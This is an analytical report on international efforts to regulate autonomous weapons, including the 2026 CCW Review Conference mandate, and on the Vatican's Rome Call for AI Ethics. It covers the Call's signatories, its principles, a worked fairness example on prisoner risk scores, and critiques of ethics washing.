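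On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), renewed a joint appeal they had first made in 2023. They warned that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", and called for immediate negotiations on a binding treaty. They wanted prohibitions and restrictions but, as the Associated Press noted, not a blanket ban. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave in ways users cannot predict, and restrict the rest. Francis's request, as worded, was broader. The ICRC's version is easier to turn into law because it would not ban missile defences and it specifies what a government would have to give up.

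### The votes in New York

Most governments have said they want rules. In November 2024, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The committee vote in 2025 was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Israel and the United States, which had voted in favour the year before, joined the opponents. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the 2025 text "a modest approach" because it only encouraged states to keep exchanging views.

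The 2026 resolution went further and called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. On 29 October the committee approved it by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The same five states voted against it, and China abstained. However, General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the CCW, which meets in Geneva, decides by consensus, so the large majority carried little weight there.

In a report adopted by consensus on 4 September, the experts said that states should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They also warned against relying too much on a machine's judgement and said that responsibility cannot pass to machines. These measures resemble the "ever greater" human control that Francis wanted as a first step. The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly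 restated general principles of existing law and had not agreed on what to prohibit.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and was in trouble from the first day, when Russia blocked the agenda. The members never did adopt one. By the middle of the week, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 countries favoured binding rules. 日本時事新聞 compared the proposals and the result:

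| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of states | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting of states | 15 days a year |
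| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is left open | Report to the 2028 meeting of states | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Both points are fair, but a state could also stop following such a document whenever it became inconvenient.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafting through the last night. Supporters of a treaty kept offering weaker wording, from a "protocol" to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed,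 and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Russia therefore refused the word, and the United States opposed binding rules more generally. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected. Under it, the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol, and to report in 2028.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That view has some merit, because the experts will now write the instrument itself, whereas their previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", as their chair described it in a United Nations transcript. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed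 to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The ICRC's judgement seems more accurate, because the experts also work by consensus, and any one government can prevent them from recommending a binding protocol in 2028.

Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW. Willing governments did this after the CCW did not ban landmines or cluster munitions, negotiating separate treaties in 1997 and 2008, and the Holy See joined both. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could contain the prohibition Francis wanted, though the United States and Russia probably wouldn't sign it. The CCW's experts start on their own text in Geneva on 1 March 2027.

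## The Rome Call for AI Ethics

Francis asked governments to ban a type of weapon, but for civilian AI he endorsed the Rome Call, a much softer measure that companies, universities and religious leaders can sign without waiting for a law. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched it on 28 February 2020, at the end of a congress called "RenAIssance". McCormick (2020), in *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, reported that the academy drafted the text, and that IBM and Microsoft hosted its representatives and gave feedback.

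The first five signatories were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation. Kelly told McCormick that he knew of no earlier case of the Vatican issuing definite guidelines on a technology and inviting a big technology company to sign them. Two of the companies due to follow the principles had also commented on the draft.

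### Six principles and what signing involves

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has sections on ethics, education and rights, and ends with six principles:

- transparency: AI systems must "in principle" be explainable;
- inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit;
- responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly;
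- impartiality: they must not create bias or act on it;
- reliability: AI systems must work reliably;
- security and privacy: the systems must work securely and respect the privacy of users.

*AI and Ethics*, a critique by the American interfaith group AI and Faith, compared the Rome Call's list of principles with statements from more than thirty other organisations and found it one of the briefest and least explained. The fifth principle defines reliability circularly, as working reliably. The critique also objected that signatories face no consequences for breaking a principle.

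The Rome Call is more specific in the pages before its list of principles. It proposes a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic and purpose of a program that makes decisions about them. It also says that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and names facial recognition as a technology that needs new regulation.

In the text of the Call, the sponsors only "express their desire to work together". The RenAIssance Foundation, which Francis set up in April 2021 and which promotes the Call, goes further on its page *The call*, where it says that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. On its *Join Us* page, the foundation requires organisations to make concrete commitments, report on what they have done, promote the principles and publicise the Call. In return, they join a network and appear on the website. The foundation also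 wants signatories that have not acted against the principles, but it mentions no audit or removal procedure on the page.

### Algor-ethics

Francis was using the word "algor-ethics" by November 2019, before the Call existed, and its meaning has varied. In his *Address to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*, Francis (2023) explained it as "ethical reflection on the use of algorithms", which requires no technical work. The Call uses the word for "ethics by design", an approach that engineers follow from the start of each algorithm's development.

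Benanti and Smith met while working on the Call, as McClenahan (2024) reported for OSV News, and Benanti became the foundation's scientific director. In *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, an interview with the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, he argued that a machine able to refuse someone a loan or affect a trial must take account of human values as well as execute code, so people must put those values in a form it can compute.

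This is the most useful of the three meanings because it gives engineers something to do. Unlike the other two, it also makes clear that someone has to choose the values and state them precisely. This is difficult because two people who both favour fairness may disagree about how to define it in a formula.

### Who has joined

Eight universities, including Florida, Navarra and Johannesburg, signed the Rome Call at a summit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana in October 2022, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024). On 10 January 2023, Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, representing the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed with Paglia at the Vatican. The network company Cisco signed on 24 April 2024, according to the Holy See Press Office (2024). Vatican News (2024) reported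 that Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, had joined that spring.

The largest religious signing took place in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024, less than four weeks after the G7 address. Participants included Buddhist, Shinto, Hindu, Sikh and Bahá'í leaders. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reported eleven religions and sixteen new signatories. The organisers argued that the Call represents "most people on the planet" because 85 percent of the world's people identify with a religious tradition. This overstates the Call's support, since nobody asked those believers whether they agreed with it. A *Hiroshima Addendum* applied the six principles to generative AI. Under transparency, for example, users must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately.

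Later signatories include the chip company Qualcomm (June 2025) and the software company Salesforce (October 2025). The foundation added the Ursuline Academy, a Dallas school, to its civil-society page in November 2025 and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, a Muslim association, in January 2026. In November 2026 the academy agreed to work more closely with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, according to the foundation.

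Fortune (2020) reported that Google, Amazon and Facebook were missing from the launch. In *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), the foundation named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the global technology companies that had already signed. The list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which make the strongest models of late 2026.

### Can people agree on principles but not on values?

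Francis told the G7 leaders that people find it increasingly hard to agree on major social questions, and he blamed this partly on a fading sense of human dignity. He thought people might not be able to agree on a single worldwide ranking of values, but could still find "shared principles with which to address and resolve dilemmas". He said this was why the Rome Call was created.

The idea is sensible, within limits. A Buddhist abbot and an atheist engineer may disagree about what a good life is and still both want a court to explain its rulings. Ciucci, the priest who runs the foundation as secretary general, helped coordinate the Hiroshima meeting. In Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*, he said that if religions discussed theology together "we will never get out of it alive", but that they could all sit down to do something for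 humanity. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain made a similar point about human rights in the 1940s. He reported that people with opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

The Rome Call does not rank its principles or say who should decide when two of them conflict. Suppose a hospital can make its cancer screening more accurate only by using a program that no doctor can explain. The screening would become more reliable but less transparent. The hospital would have to decide which matters more, and people who rank values differently would disagree about that decision. Francis was right that people can agree on principles without agreeing on how to rank them, but wrong to suggest that such agreement is enough to resolve dilemmas.

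They might agree on a procedure instead. Courts settle disputes between people who share few values because both sides accept who the judge is and how to appeal. The Call has no passages on trade-offs or on redress for people who are harmed, though, as AI and Faith pointed out, the European Commission's expert group had included both in its own guidelines.

### A score for a prisoner who wants to go home

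Francis described a program that helps judges decide whether to grant home confinement. It predicts the likelihood that a prisoner will reoffend from the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment, and it has access to the prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis did not test this program against the six principles, but doing so shows how much guidance they give.

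| Principle | What it would require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The judge and the prisoner can find out why the score is high | Whether the seller may keep the formula secret |
| Inclusion | The designers consider prisoners as well as courts | What to do when a victim's needs conflict with the prisoner's |
| Responsibility | Somebody answers for a wrong score | Whether that is the judge, the prison service or the seller |
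| Impartiality | The score does not penalise an ethnic group | Which measure of bias to use |
| Reliability | The predictions are dependable | How many errors are acceptable, and which kind is worse |
| Security and privacy | The prisoner's file is safe from outsiders | Whether a credit rating belongs in the file at all |

The last row has an odd gap. The drafters protected the privacy "of users", but the user here is the judge.

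Secrecy is a problem in such cases. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider scores from the commercial program COMPAS at sentencing, although its maker treated the method as a trade secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits. A company could refuse to explain its formula while arguing that it is explainable "in principle".

Impartiality is harder because a program can be equally accurate for two groups by some measures and still wrongly label harmless people more often in one of them. In a hypothetical example, the program assesses two ethnic groups of 100 prisoners each. In the first group 50 would reoffend if released, and in the second 20 would. The program labels 50 people in the first group high-risk, of whom 40 would reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 16 would. In both groups, a high-risk label is right 80 percent of the time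 and the program catches 80 percent of future offenders. But it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 harmless prisoners in the first group, or 20 percent, and only 4 of 80 in the second, or 5 percent, so a harmless prisoner in the first group is four times as likely to stay in prison by mistake.

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica judged COMPAS to be biased because it had wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind the program replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. Researchers then proved that no imperfect program can meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates, because a label that is equally reliable for both must produce unequal error rates of some kind. The Rome Call's principle of impartiality does not specify which inequality a court should accept.

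Deleting ethnic origin from the data would not remove the bias, because education and credit rating can reveal much of the same information. It would also make the bias harder to find, since comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. Recording a prisoner's ethnic origin therefore helps in checking for impartiality but reduces the prisoner's privacy.

Francis had a deeper objection, which none of the six principles covers. He wrote that people are always developing and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. This is too strong as a criticism of prediction, because a risk score of 30 percent already allows that most prisoners with that score will not reoffend, and a judge without a program also has to guess. His concern about who makes the final decision is better, since a court could explain, test and secure its program and still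 decide every case by the score. In January 2023, Francis called it unacceptable to entrust a decision about an asylum seeker's life and future to an algorithm.

### Has signing changed anything?

The foundation's *Mission Report* describes conferences, signings, a research paper on migration and a series of videos that Smith posted, but it does not report any check on what signatories did. When FAO marked the first anniversary in 2021, the signatories vouched for their own commitment. IBM said that its Principles for Trust and Transparency already contained the same six principles, which suggests that signing required little of the company.

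In June 2020, three months after the launch, two signatories restricted their sales of facial recognition, which the Call had named as a risk. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. These decisions are the best candidates for a change in conduct due to the Call, but the protests over the police killing of George Floyd explain them much better. The protests also explain why Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own system in the same week.

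The Rome Call does not mention weapons. Its drafters hoped that AI would help to "build and maintain international peace", and the Holy See Press Office (2024) reported that the organisers in Hiroshima appealed separately for an end to all armed conflicts. The Canadian Council of Churches' *Rome Call for AI Ethics* page gives the weaponisation of AI as one reason its science group joined in October 2024, so some signatories seem to think the Call covers more than it does. The Rome Declaration of July 2026, a separate document, does cover weapons. Bartonitschek, in *Rom* (2026), reported that 200 scientists, politicians and church representatives demanded binding rules on AI and wanted decisions about war and nuclear weapons reserved for humans.

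### Respectability or groundwork for law

Critics suspected from the start that the companies were getting papal approval for little in return. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) pointed out that Microsoft already professed these values, and described the charge of "ethics washing", in which companies use vague promises to deflect criticism and avoid regulation. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020), said that "specificity is critical".

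A defender can answer that the drafters themselves asked for law, since they called legal regulations "absolutely indispensable" in some cases and wanted new rules for risky technologies. RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020) described the Church's hope more modestly, as lending "meaning if not governance frameworks" to the use of AI. Principles can also turn into law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 refers back to the Commission's ethics guidelines, and since February 2025 it has banned programs that predict crime from a person's profile or personality alone. But those guidelines appeared in 2019, before the Rome Call. The defence holds for voluntary principles in general, but the critics are closer to the truth about the Rome Call.

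Francis treated the Call as insufficient on its own. Immediately after endorsing it, he warned that AI might limit people's view of the world to "realities expressible in numbers" and so strengthen the technocratic paradigm. The prisoner's score shows how this could happen without any bad intent. An understaffed prison service might adopt the program because it is quick, and after a few years its officials might consider little besides the score. Francis's remedy was "healthy politics", by which he meant politics that looks beyond immediate interests and draws on many kinds of expertise. He concluded that everyone should use AI well but that "the onus is on politics" to make good use possible, though he did not say which laws he wanted.

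Leo XIV was more definite in paragraphs 106 and 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he asked for legal frameworks, independent oversight and open debate about whose values developers align AI with. Alignment means making a system act on the goals and values its makers intend. His demand for open debate addresses the weak point of algor-ethics. The Rome Call sought a consensus among politicians, international organisations, researchers and non-governmental organisations about which principles to build into AI, but it left out the general public and anyone in the prisoner's position.

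Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah supported part of this at the encyclical's launch. According to The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026), he acknowledged that commercial and geopolitical pressures on AI laboratories often conflict with ethical restraint, and agreed that outside oversight is necessary. These pressures are the best argument for law over pledges, because a company that restrains itself alone may lose business to competitors unless a law restrains them too.

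But governments can also apply the pressure. The Week noted that at the time of the launch, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Trump administration because it had refused to give the American military unrestricted access to parts of its technology. Francis had assumed that politicians would restrain the technocratic paradigm, but in this dispute the company was defending limits on the use of AI and the government wanted them removed. An overseer would therefore need to be independent of both.
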